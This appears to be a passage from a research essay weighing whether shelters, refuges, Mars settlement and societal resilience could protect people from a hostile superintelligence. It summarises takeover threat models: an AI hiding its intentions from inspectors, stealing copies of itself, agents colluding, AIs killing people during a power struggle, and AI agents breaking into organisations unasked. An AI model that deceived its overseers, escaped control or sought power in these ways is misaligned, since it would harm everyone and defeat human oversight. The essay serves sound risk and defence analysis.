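Each thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by only 20 days. A forecast for a year ahead would need an initial error of about one part in 10⁵⁵, which no instrument could approach. A superintelligence might build better instruments and use them better, but it could not deduce the digits they failed to measure. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who likewise observes that past a certain point more computing power does not help "because uncertainty dominates".

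AI Impacts also asks whether human brains are chaotic, since a superintelligence might then be unable to predict what people would do. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically in some conditions and not in others, so it is uncertain whether a whole brain is chaotic. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that brains reliably do very improbable things, such as getting people to the moon, so they must be orderly enough for some purposes. A superintelligence could also defeat people it cannot predict, by watching what they do and reacting.

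Genewein and colleagues describe an ideal learner, AIXI, that would perform best on average across all tasks a computer can represent. No computer could carry out the calculations AIXI requires, so real systems can only approach its performance. Intelligence therefore has an upper limit, but that limit appears to be far above human level. The known limits rule out an all-powerful AI, but not one powerful enough to overcome humanity's defences.

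### Intelligence and power

Kraus objects to the book's story because intelligence isn't the same as power. Sable overcomes one obstacle after another, but people might have stopped it at each one. Better security at the AI company could have prevented it from stealing a copy of itself, and better security in laboratories could have prevented the pandemic. Even an AI that got past these defences would need to run experiments, build factories and obtain materials before it could use a new technology.

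Physical delays limit how much an AI can gain by thinking faster. Suppose half of a project's time goes on thinking and half on waiting for cells to grow, machines to arrive or concrete to set. An AI that thought a thousand times faster would finish only about twice as fast, because almost all of the remaining time would be waiting. If waiting took up just a tenth of the original time, the AI would finish about ten times as fast.

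Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would reduce the waiting in its work by running simulations, extracting everything it could from existing data and designing its technology to work despite the remaining uncertainty. They add that it would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research but doubts that inventing self-copying factories would be easy, especially for a system only moderately better than humans. Neither side can say how much waiting an unknown technology would require.

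A patient AI might not need to invent anything to gain factories and workers, because people could profit from providing them to a useful AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if the cost of computing fell fourfold each year, a task that needs a billion dollars of computing today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. Businesses would then have strong reasons to use AI almost everywhere. Robots could let it act directly in the physical world. RAND warns policymakers that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", though it expects existing safety practices to reduce the danger if companies apply them properly.

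The best answer to the objection that intelligence isn't power is that a superintelligence would have both if people had already put it in charge of ports, power stations and weapons. The objection's strength therefore depends on how much control people hand over before any conflict begins, which they can still influence.

Waiting would also be risky for the AI. It would have to hide its intentions from everyone who inspected it, perhaps for years, and its developers might retrain or replace it in the meantime. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast language models could read its memories, emails and outputs for signs of malice. He also expects that billions of other capable AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appeared, and some of them might help people resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans wouldn't know how to keep those agents on humanity's side and that the agents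 might cooperate with one another instead. Kraus replies that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent widespread collusion. The second premise therefore depends partly on the first, because if developers could align some powerful systems well enough, those systems could help people resist a misaligned one.

### Frictions on the way to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues also consider frictions that could slow or stop AI's progress before it became superintelligent, such as diminishing returns. If each equal gain in ability requires a multiple of the computing power the last one did, even exponential growth in computing power would produce only slow progress. Research also tends to take more effort and money as a field matures, so even if AI researchers worked much faster, discoveries might become harder at the same rate. Growth in investment might falter, and more capable models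 might need so much more computing power that companies could run fewer of them.

Developers could also run out of high-quality training data. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get around this fairly smoothly by training models on data they generate in simulations and in the real world. Tasks that still required people would become bottlenecks, but that would also increase the pressure to automate those tasks.

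Another possible friction, the "abstraction barrier", follows from an argument of Lawrence's. People can take in and pass on information only slowly, so they must form compact ideas about how the world works. A machine that can read whole libraries has less need for such ideas and may never learn to form them. Training on human writing seems to teach models many human ideas, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this is enough. They leave open how large all these frictions are. If the frictions proved strong, AI might be what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet.

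These frictions affect how far ahead of everyone else the first dangerous system would be, though they would not stop a superintelligence once it arrived. If progress were slow, several companies would probably have systems of similar ability, and defenders could use some of them. If AI researchers removed one obstacle after another within months, the first superintelligence might face people whose best tools were a generation or more behind.

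### What "any defence" would require

Someone who believes that most defences would fail should look for any that would work and build those. To show that none would work, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show much more than that a superintelligence would be superior to humans.

To overcome every defence, a superintelligence would already have to be far enough ahead of people when it first acted. It would also have to acquire the physical means to win without anyone noticing in time to stop it. And it would fail if a defence based on a mathematical or physical limit denied it something it needed to win. An unbreakable code would not stop it if it could win without reading the messages.

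The claim that a superintelligence could overcome every defence also requires that no other superintelligence could be on humanity's side. *Option control* discusses the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligence from gaining a decisive advantage. If this is true, every purely human defence fails, but a superintelligent ally might still protect humanity. To rule that out, one would have to show that people could not build or trust such an ally, or that it would side with the attacker.

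The last condition is about combinations of defences. RAND thinks an AI would need four things to cause extinction. If it had a 90% chance of obtaining each, and the chances were independent, it would obtain all four only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so defences that each failed nine times out of ten would together stop about a third of attempts. The combination would be almost useless only if the AI's chance at every step were close to 100%, or if the defences were weak to begin with and the abilities that got it past one also got it past nearly all the others.

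## Shelters, stockpiles and who might survive

If every defence failed, some people might still hope to survive in a well-stocked shelter. A shelter that worked would lower *e*, the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. Several leading figures in AI have made such preparations, though mostly for other dangers.

### Bunkers, basements and filtered air

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team that "we're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI", as Karen Hao reported in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) explain in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* that Sutskever expected governments around the world to covet such a powerful technology, and thought the scientists who built it would need protection from people who wanted it. Nothing in the account suggests that he expected the bunker to stop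 the AI itself.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has prepared for longer. Dupré's *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* quotes the list he gave *The New Yorker* in 2016: guns, gold, potassium iodide (which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine), antibiotics, batteries, water, Israeli army gas masks and a large piece of land in Big Sur, on the California coast. These supplies suit a nuclear war, an epidemic or a breakdown of public order. In 2025 Altman told the comedian Theo Von that he also had basements heavily reinforced with concrete. Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid ‘people dropping bombs again’* connects them with a fear of war.

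Altman, the head of OpenAI, doesn't think any of this would protect him from a hostile AI, and on this point he agrees with the people who want to stop him. At a *Wall Street Journal* event in October 2023, an interviewer asked whether he was worried enough about AI to have a bunker ready. According to Business Insider, he replied that he had "structures" but not a bunker, and that "none of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong".

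Other rich people have been building shelters too. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has an underground space of about 5,000 square feet in Hawaii, which he calls a "little shelter". But fear of AI can't explain most of the demand. The bunker company Rising S told Business Insider that customers had ordered 200 of its 232 high-end bunkers in the five years up to 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Some preparation is much cheaper. *Sealing my House Against Pathogens*, by the blogger chillphysicsenjoyer, describes an attempt to turn a British flat into a shelter against airborne disease. A fan would blow outside air into the sealed flat through a HEPA filter, which traps very fine particles. This would keep the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air would leak out through any remaining gaps rather than carry germs in. The blogger is only testing parts that could be installed quickly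 in an emergency. The design makes sense against a virus, but an attacker could stop the fan by cutting off the electricity.

### What the research on refuges shows

Most private shelters are meant to save their owners. Researchers have asked whether a refuge could save humanity by keeping enough people alive to start again.

Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, argues for building shelters. He borrows the idea of a safety barrier from engineers, who assume that a complicated system will fail in ways they haven't foreseen and add independent protections to limit the damage. His barrier against extinction is an underground refuge for about 150 people aged 18 to 40, in a secret location far from any city. It would have a small nuclear reactor, indoor farms, fish tanks and provisions for at least a few decades. People would live there all the time, because a slow-acting germ could infect those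 outside before anyone raised an alarm. A new group would replace them every year or so, after spending several weeks in quarantine.

Jebari compares the refuge's cost with that of an Ohio-class submarine, which carries a crew of 155 and costs about $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, the refuge would be cheap for a government. *Islands as refuges for surviving* mentions converting old nuclear submarines into refuges and lists this among the most cost-effective options.

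Beckstead (2015) is more sceptical in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*. A refuge is useful only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way that nobody outside could. Many disasters don't meet all three conditions. An earthquake leaves so many survivors that a refuge makes no difference, while some hypothetical physics accidents would destroy the refuge too. Beckstead puts runaway AI in the same "overkill" group as an alien invasion, because such a hostile force "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors".

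Beckstead also points out that many people already live in something like a refuge. Nuclear submarine crews can stay underwater for more than 90 days. By 1986 Switzerland had blast shelters for over 85% of its citizens. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern technology and rarely meet outsiders who might infect them. A new refuge would therefore matter most if its occupants were the only survivors, or the only ones able to rebuild an advanced society. Beckstead found only two proposed disasters in which they alone might survive the destruction itself, and he doubts both: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radioactive cobalt. He thinks a refuge is more likely to help in the months after a collapse, when it might be the only place that still had food, skilled people and a working organisation.

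A whole country could also serve as a refuge. Boyd and Wilson examined which of 38 island nations could feed themselves after a nuclear war had filled the upper atmosphere with soot. They used published estimates of how far each country's harvests would fall to check whether it could still produce 2,200 kilocalories per person per day. In the worst case, with 150 million tonnes of soot, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could.

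Food alone would not keep an industrial society going. New Zealand imports refined fuel and many machine parts, so its farms and power stations could break down one after another if trade stopped. Boyd and Wilson think it might fall back to something like 18th-century farming. People who retreated to private shelters there would face these problems too. Peter Thiel, a founder of the software company Palantir, obtained a New Zealand passport and reportedly plans to go there if society collapses.

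*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on nuclear war, asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, solar storms and large cyberattacks. It concludes that no place on Earth is resilient to all of them, although Australia does well against the widest range. Some helpful qualities conflict with each other. Isolation, for instance, keeps out disease but makes it harder to import spare parts. The review does not cover AI takeover, so its results apply to AI only where AI causes one of the disasters it studied.

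### When a refuge would work

These studies suggest that a refuge can save humanity if the danger ends before the supplies do, nothing is searching for the people inside, and enough people and skills remain for a recovery. With a hostile superintelligence, probably none of these conditions would hold.

A takeover has no natural end. Radiation decays, soot settles and epidemics run out of people to infect, but a superintelligence could maintain and improve itself indefinitely. The private shelters in Beckstead's survey hold supplies for six months to five years, and even Jebari's refuge would eventually have to open. In an essay on billionaires' bunkers, the anonymous writer A. Nobody adds that bunkers depend on outside suppliers for repairs and that their occupants couldn't wait for the danger to pass. A. Nobody is far too certain that an AI would hunt down every survivor, but stored food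 would run out even if it didn't.

A refuge would also be difficult to hide from a superintelligence. Buying the land, pouring the concrete and delivering the food all leave records, and the reactor gives off heat. Jebari wants the location to be a state secret, which might keep out desperate neighbours, but an AI that had taken over the state could probably read its files. The AI might leave the occupants alone if it had no reason to attack them, but they would die if it later took their land or changed the climate.

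The third condition depends partly on how many people survive. Jebari takes about 80 people as the minimum for the species to persist, well below the few thousand that Vermeer suggested. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, warns that 100 people couldn't run an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. He suggests including real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. Against a superintelligence, people could probably recover only as far as the AI allowed. A few families gathering berries might not bother it, but a community that rebuilt power stations and computers could look like a threat.

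Refuges do much better against the smaller disasters that AI might cause or make more likely.

| Disaster | Does the danger end? | Does it search for survivors? | Could people rebuild? | Most useful preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile superintelligence | Probably not | It could | Only if the AI let them | Very little |
| Pandemic that people start with AI's help | Usually, though perhaps after years | No | Probably | Filtered air, isolation, supplies |
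| Long failure of power or networks | Once people repair or replace them | No | Yes | Water, food, medicine, a radio |
| War over advanced AI | Usually | Soldiers might, for a few people | Probably | Distance from targets, a blast or fallout shelter |

Shelters make the most sense against an AI-assisted pandemic. Terrorists with a chatbot's help might make a dangerous virus, but the virus could not search for people in hiding. Experience with COVID-19 suggests that isolation can work for a large population. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* draws lessons from China and Western Australia, whose governments were highly motivated to keep the disease out. It also notes that China struggled against the later Omicron variant and that Western Australia eventually chose to open its borders. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological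 Threats* combines 14 national indicators into a score from 0 to 1 and ranks Australia first with 0.71, followed by New Zealand with 0.64 and Iceland with 0.58.

If a hostile AI released the virus itself, it could wait for survivors to emerge and then release another. Isolated communities, which Vermeer's team thought would be hardest to reach, might gain some time, but that would help only if someone could use it to defeat the AI.

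In a long power cut, a cupboard of supplies is more useful than a bunker, because most people's homes would be undamaged and they would mainly need water, food, warmth and medicine until services returned. A household can store enough for a few weeks. Getting through a much longer outage depends on national reserves and repairs.

Sutskever described the danger of a war during the transition to superintelligence. If one country seemed about to build a decisive weapon, its rivals might bomb data centres, kidnap researchers or even use nuclear weapons. Beckstead cites a 1979 American government estimate that an all-out nuclear war with Russia would kill 35 to 77% of Americans within 30 days. Shelters could therefore save a great many lives. But a bunker full of OpenAI's best scientists would itself be a target, so they might be safer spread out.

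### Mars as a backup

Elon Musk and others have proposed a settlement on Mars as insurance against disasters on Earth. It would protect its residents from an asteroid strike or a pandemic on Earth, since the effects of either would not easily reach Mars, but it would be expensive and take a long time to build.

Jebari estimates the cost of a Moon settlement by scaling up a plan for a four-person base that would cost about $35 billion to build. A settlement for eighty people would cost roughly $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year, and he thinks the first stages of a Mars colony would probably cost more. Mars settlers would face radiation on the eight- or nine-month journey, and nobody knows whether children could grow up healthily in a third of Earth's gravity. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* is more hopeful and suggests that space agencies could share the cost by adding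 refuges to missions with scientific, political or commercial aims.

A Mars colony would probably come too late. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ concluded from Musk's own timetable that a crew might leave around 2031, and called a successful colony after that "anyone's guess". That departure would come about four years after Lifland and colleagues expect an automated AI researcher. An early colony would also rely on Earth for medicines, electronics and spare parts, and an AI in control of Earth could stop sending them.

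A superintelligence could still reach a self-sufficient colony on Mars, which would protect people only from disasters that stay on Earth. Radio signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so an AI on Earth could attack the computers that the settlers would depend on for air. It could also send machines, since it would be better than humans at building rockets. An AI that wanted more energy and raw materials would have a reason to go to Mars whether or not people lived there.

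### Whether a takeover would kill everyone

All this assumes that an AI in control of the world would want people dead or not care whether they lived. That is the third premise of the argument against preparation. A 2015 post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell judged extinction much less likely than a lesser catastrophe for every global risk its author knew of, "with the possible exception of advanced artificial intelligence".

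Soares defends the premise in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" around while it worked on other projects. People might try to switch it off or build a competing AI. It could also find a better use for the resources that keep people alive, such as making extra fuel for its space probes. Soares and Yudkowsky also doubt that an AI would care about people in the right way.

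Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die, and humanity would have a 25% chance of going extinct within 300 years. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he gives a number for each step, so readers can see which steps matter most.

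Greenblatt thinks most of the extinction risk comes from industrial expansion. AIs that built factories and power plants as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, and people would die as a side effect. But sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually collect from space. The AIs might therefore do so even if they cared only very slightly about keeping people alive.

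Such a wish could come from the AI's training. It could also come from a bargain. The AI might expect to meet aliens who cared about humans and would reward it for sparing them, or it might take part in what philosophers call acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85%. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive would fail, because the AI was in a great hurry, because several AIs were racing each other, or because it never got round to such a minor goal. This gives

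0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

or about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. He also sees a 30% chance that the AI would care a good deal more, and some chance that it would not want to expand quickly. After allowing for these, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

People could also die in the struggle for power. An AI barely strong enough to win might start a pandemic to improve its odds, and failed attempts by other AIs could kill many people. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. An AI might also have picked up goals about people during training that led it to kill them or alter them beyond recognition. He gives this a 4% chance of causing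 extinction.

| Cause of death | Greenblatt's chance of extinction | What would decide who survived | Could a shelter help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Whether the AI cared even slightly about people | Hardly |
| The struggle for power | 5% | How strong the AI was, and whether killing people helped it win | Sometimes |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | What the AI wanted from people | Hardly |

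The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in the discussion of Soares's post. He agreed that a takeover could well kill billions of people but put the chance closer to 50% than 99%. Like Greenblatt, he thinks an AI would gain so little by killing everyone that a little concern for humans could save them.

One reader of Greenblatt's notes accepts his reasoning but gives only a 10 to 15% chance that an AI would care even a little about humans. The reader argues that if developers had trained an AI to value people for their own sake, they would have solved most of the alignment problem, and the AI would probably not have taken over. If they had only partly succeeded, the AI might fill its computers with crude simulated humans who constantly praised it. The reader also doubts that aliens would mind the loss of humanity in particular when they could create other happy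 beings instead.

The dispute is mainly about how likely a slight motive is. If the chance is 15% instead of 85%, the chance that the motive exists and is enough falls from 68% to 12% (0.15 × 0.8), even if the rest of Greenblatt's estimate stays the same. Nobody has measured how likely the motive is, and no experiment on today's models could settle it.

Greenblatt is right that an AI can care about people a little without caring enough to leave them in charge, just as a property developer may pay to move some rare newts without cancelling the building. So AI developers could fail to prevent a takeover and still leave the AI with some concern for human life. But the reader is right that the AI's concern might be for the wrong thing. Greenblatt partly allows for this by counting people as dead if the AI changes them drastically without their consent.

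Soares's point about clever antagonists is strongest during the struggle for power, when people could still harm the AI, and weaker once the AI is completely secure. Greenblatt agrees that an AI with incomplete control might kill most people to protect its position, but notes that it might also want human allies for a while. So the third premise remains unproven, and a takeover might or might not kill everyone.

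Survival would still be a poor outcome in most of these cases. Greenblatt stresses that people would have permanently lost power over their future, and he doesn't think moderate disagreement about the death toll should change what anyone does now. An AI that cared only slightly about people might let the oceans boil and keep people alive in a shelter that it had built, and it would choose who went in.

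The struggle for power is the only part of Greenblatt's estimate in which private preparation could make much difference. In the 85% of cases where industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt estimates that the struggle kills a quarter of humanity on average, or about 21% of people overall (0.25 × 0.85). A filtered room might save some of these people from a pandemic, but the AI would then control the world, and their lives would depend on its goals like everyone else's.

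### What a shelter is worth

Adding up how much a shelter would help in different disasters makes its value easier to judge. Suppose someone is thinking of joining a refuge with filtered air and several years of supplies. The table gives illustrative figures for the chance of three disasters over the next 20 years and the person's chance of surviving each.

| Disaster | Chance of disaster | Survival without refuge | Survival with refuge | Gain in overall chance of survival |
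|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 50% | 50.5% | 0.05 percentage points |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 5% | 80% | 95% | 0.75 percentage points |
| Long failure of power and networks | 10% | 98% | 99.5% | 0.15 percentage points |
| Total | | | | 0.95 percentage points |

Each gain is the chance of the disaster multiplied by the improvement in survival. For the pandemic, the gain is 5% of 15 percentage points, or 0.75 points. The pandemic accounts for almost four-fifths of the refuge's value, and the takeover for about a twentieth.

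Someone who became much more afraid of superintelligence would have little extra reason to join the refuge. If the chance of a takeover rose from 10% to 30%, the total gain from joining would rise only from 0.95 to 1.05 percentage points. Yudkowsky and Soares would say the refuge would not help at all in a takeover, but if they are right, the total would fall only to 0.9. On these numbers, a person could decide whether to join without first deciding who is right about superintelligence.

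How a refuge compares with prevention depends on whose survival counts. Suppose a policy lowered the chance of a takeover from 10% to 9%. If everyone had a 50% chance of surviving a takeover, the policy would raise each person's chance of survival by half a percentage point, which is less than the refuge offers its members. But among 8 billion people, the policy would save 40 million lives on average, while a refuge for 150 people would save between one and two.

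## Making society more resilient

Shelters protect only the people inside them, but governments, businesses and public services can also try to protect everyone else by making society harder to damage and quicker to repair. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this societal resilience and groups measures by whether they help a society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a shock. Such measures could lower *g* by keeping a disaster from becoming global, and lower *e* by helping survivors recover.

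### The measures and how well they work

The table gives some of Bengio and colleagues' examples for two kinds of attack that people might carry out with AI's help.

| Function | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | DNA manufacturers screen orders and check who their customers are | Users log in with more than a password; experts search for weak points |
| Absorb | Early detection, contact tracing, quarantine | Operators isolate infected machines while backup systems keep vital services running |
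| Recover | Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment | Staff rebuild systems from offline copies without paying a ransom |
| Adapt | Stronger international rules on biosecurity | Incident reports and incentives for better security |

Someone who wanted to build a virus could order pieces of its genetic material from a company that makes DNA. If the company compares each order with known dangerous sequences, it can refuse the order before anyone makes anything harmful. This DNA screening works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from a textbook or a chatbot. It could also stop an AI that had to buy from the same companies, unless the AI could disguise the sequence or find a supplier that didn't check.

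Another measure is to keep people involved, so that someone can take over a vital service if its AI system fails or behaves strangely. But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that a person who has to approve every decision either starts approving them without scrutiny or loses out to a less careful competitor. They prefer monitoring that alerts people when something looks wrong, and automatic circuit breakers that stop a system when it passes a safety limit.

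Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Organisations have long experience of responding to cyberattacks, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are still immature. There is little evidence of how well most measures work against harm from AI, and the examples in the table come from threats that did not involve AI. A failure in one service can also disrupt another that is otherwise resilient. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. An intelligent attacker could deliberately look for such dependencies.

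Few organisations have a strong financial reason to pay for resilience, because the benefits go to everyone and AI developers bear only part of the cost if their products do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, totalling up to £4 million. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes this will fund. By comparison, pledges for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project total $500 billion over four years.

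### Resilience instead of restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make resilience the centre of AI policy. They reject nonproliferation, the attempt to limit how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. One of their reasons is that harmful requests to a model often look like harmless ones. A thief who wants someone's password and a marketing department may both ask for a persuasive email. They would therefore focus on protecting the targets of attacks, for example with email filters, browsers that block fake websites and staff training. They expect such defences to help against a misaligned AI too.

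They also think nonproliferation would make society more fragile. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training gets cheaper every year, so a government would need ever harsher controls to keep the number of builders small. If most businesses then relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all. Similarly, in the 2000s, computer worms spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows.

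This advice stems from Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about superintelligence itself. They accept that AI will probably keep improving indefinitely, but they see no useful sense in which it would be more intelligent than people who work with AI. They focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and think people can stop capable systems from acquiring too much of it. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

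If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion, a misaligned AI would struggle to recruit the human helpers it would need at first. But *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper by researchers who work at or with the US nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, cites controlled experiments in which AI was already better than people at personalised persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that participants in most such experiments had little to lose. In one, they only had to give up a £20 bonus to charity. This is a fair criticism, but an AI might not need anyone to act against their own interests, because it could pay people well for jobs that looked harmless.

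Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their policies could backfire if they are wrong about superintelligence. They support early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more research on risks, which would help whatever happens. They also cautiously favour competition between AI companies and the release of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These policies would spread defensive tools widely, but they might also make a superintelligence harder to control, so Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to be ready to change course.

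Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its dangers justify limits on what companies release. Kapoor and Narayanan point to the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Society coped without restricting access to computers, because companies improved their browsers and operating systems, fixed flaws faster and paid people who reported them.

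That recovery is encouraging, but the attacks of those years caused financial losses rather than millions of deaths, and defenders had time to learn from them. A society can't adapt this way to a disaster that leaves nobody able to respond. The history is therefore better evidence about ordinary cybercrime than about an AI takeover.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislators to provide money, agencies to work together, and thousands of hospitals, schools and local offices to act on the advice they receive. A president, by contrast, can restrict a handful of AI companies with a single order. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. But if governments can't manage that in the next few years, resilience on the scale Kapoor and Narayanan want may be no more realistic than the restrictions they oppose.

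### AI in cyberattack and defence

Cybersecurity is the best place to look for evidence, since attackers and defenders both already use AI there. The outcome depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the relative advantage of attackers or defenders. Automated tools have been able to search software for flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan say these tools helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders have deeper access to their own systems and can fix the flaws they find.

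Newer AI systems have had some success in cyber defence. Google built an AI agent called Big Sleep to find undiscovered software flaws. According to Bengio and colleagues, it reportedly helped foil attempts to exploit one such flaw in 2025. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding tools that translate old programs from C into Rust, which would remove a common class of memory errors more lastingly than fixing them one at a time.

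Attackers are benefiting too. Analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in their operations, and in the break-ins of 2026, AI agents got into real organisations without being asked to. Attackers can also use the same programs that find flaws for defenders. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

The defender's main difficulty is repairing a flaw everywhere once someone has found it. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use the same faulty program and each has a 99% chance of repairing it in time. About ten will still be open to attack, and the chance that all of them are safe is less than one in 20,000. An attacker who wants to harm some hospital will almost certainly succeed. But society can be resilient even when some defences fail, provided the failures stay local. If the hospitals keep separate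 networks and offline backups, about 990 of them can go on treating patients, and some can take in patients from the other ten.

Defenders look worse off in biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that people working on AI and biological weapons have invested too little in defensive technologies.

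### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 that society should finish preparing its defenses during what she calls adaptation buffers, the periods between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread. At first, only one or two leading companies have a model with the new ability, and they can watch how customers use it. Later, someone releases an open-weight model that can do the same. Users can then remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

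The buffer appears to be getting shorter. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models led open-weight ones by less than a year. In May, the research organisation Epoch AI put the gap at about four months. These figures describe general ability, so the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

If a defence takes *T* months to install and the buffer lasts *B* months, defenders who start when the capability first appears will leave society exposed for *T* − *B* months. The first two installation times below are illustrative. The third is a decade, which is how long Generous and colleagues say even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take.

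| Defence | Time to install | Exposure with a 12-month buffer | Exposure with a 4-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair on a well-run network | 1 month | None | None |
| New control systems for a country's hospitals | 18 months | 6 months | 14 months |
| Modified nuclear warheads | 10 years | 9 years | 9 years 8 months |

Warheads are an extreme case, but a country would rely on them as part of its deterrent if AI helped a rival find a way to disable its weapons. With a four-month buffer, only defences that people can install very quickly or have already begun would be ready in time. The hospitals would have to order their new systems 14 months before the dangerous capability appeared.

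Preparing early requires a forecast, and AI has made forecasting harder. Generous and colleagues give the example of predicting the shapes of complex proteins. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, researchers would not have reached AlphaFold's accuracy until the 2070s, so a planner who relied on that trend would have been wrong by half a century. Governments are also reluctant to spend scarce money on threats that may never happen. Generous and colleagues say they have found no satisfactory answer to small groups gaining access to very dangerous capabilities.

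Companies could give defenders more time to prepare by granting them early access or by delaying a release. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose nonproliferation, but they agree that testing models before release could also provide this time. Theft would shorten it, because a stolen model could spread at once. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of model theft by December 2025, but they say that some necessary protections, such as securing the supply of hardware, would probably take years.

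All this concerns people who obtain a capability after the leading company does. If that company's model is misaligned, the model itself is the attacker and has the capability from the first day, so there is no buffer. Society would then depend on defences built with earlier AI systems, or on help from other systems that were nearly as strong.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks such help could be enough. He supports "defensive acceleration", or d/acc: speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in central control. In 2025 he applied the idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI takes over the world and kills almost everyone in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, republished Buterin's essay with detailed objections in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025).

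In the scenario, the AI quietly infects people in major cities with a dozen biological weapons, sets them off with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin objects that the AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. He argues that if technology advanced fast enough to cure cancer and ageing by 2029, as it does in the scenario, it would improve defence as well.

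He estimates what a few defences could do against an airborne disease. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut transmission fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together that makes

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Measles is one of the most infectious diseases known, and each case leads to about 15 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would lower that number to 0.83, and an outbreak dies out when each case causes fewer than one new case.

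The result depends heavily on how many buildings have the equipment. If a quarter of transmission happens in places without clean air, the first factor falls from 4 to about 2.3, the total falls to about 10, and each case of measles leads to roughly 1.5 others, so the disease spreads. Buterin's factors are also rough guesses, and someone designing a weapon would try to get round the defences. He hopes that a good chance of failure would deter an AI that already had a comfortable position, but he doesn't claim that people would win cleanly. He also admits that his measures against disease would not stop mosquito-sized drones.

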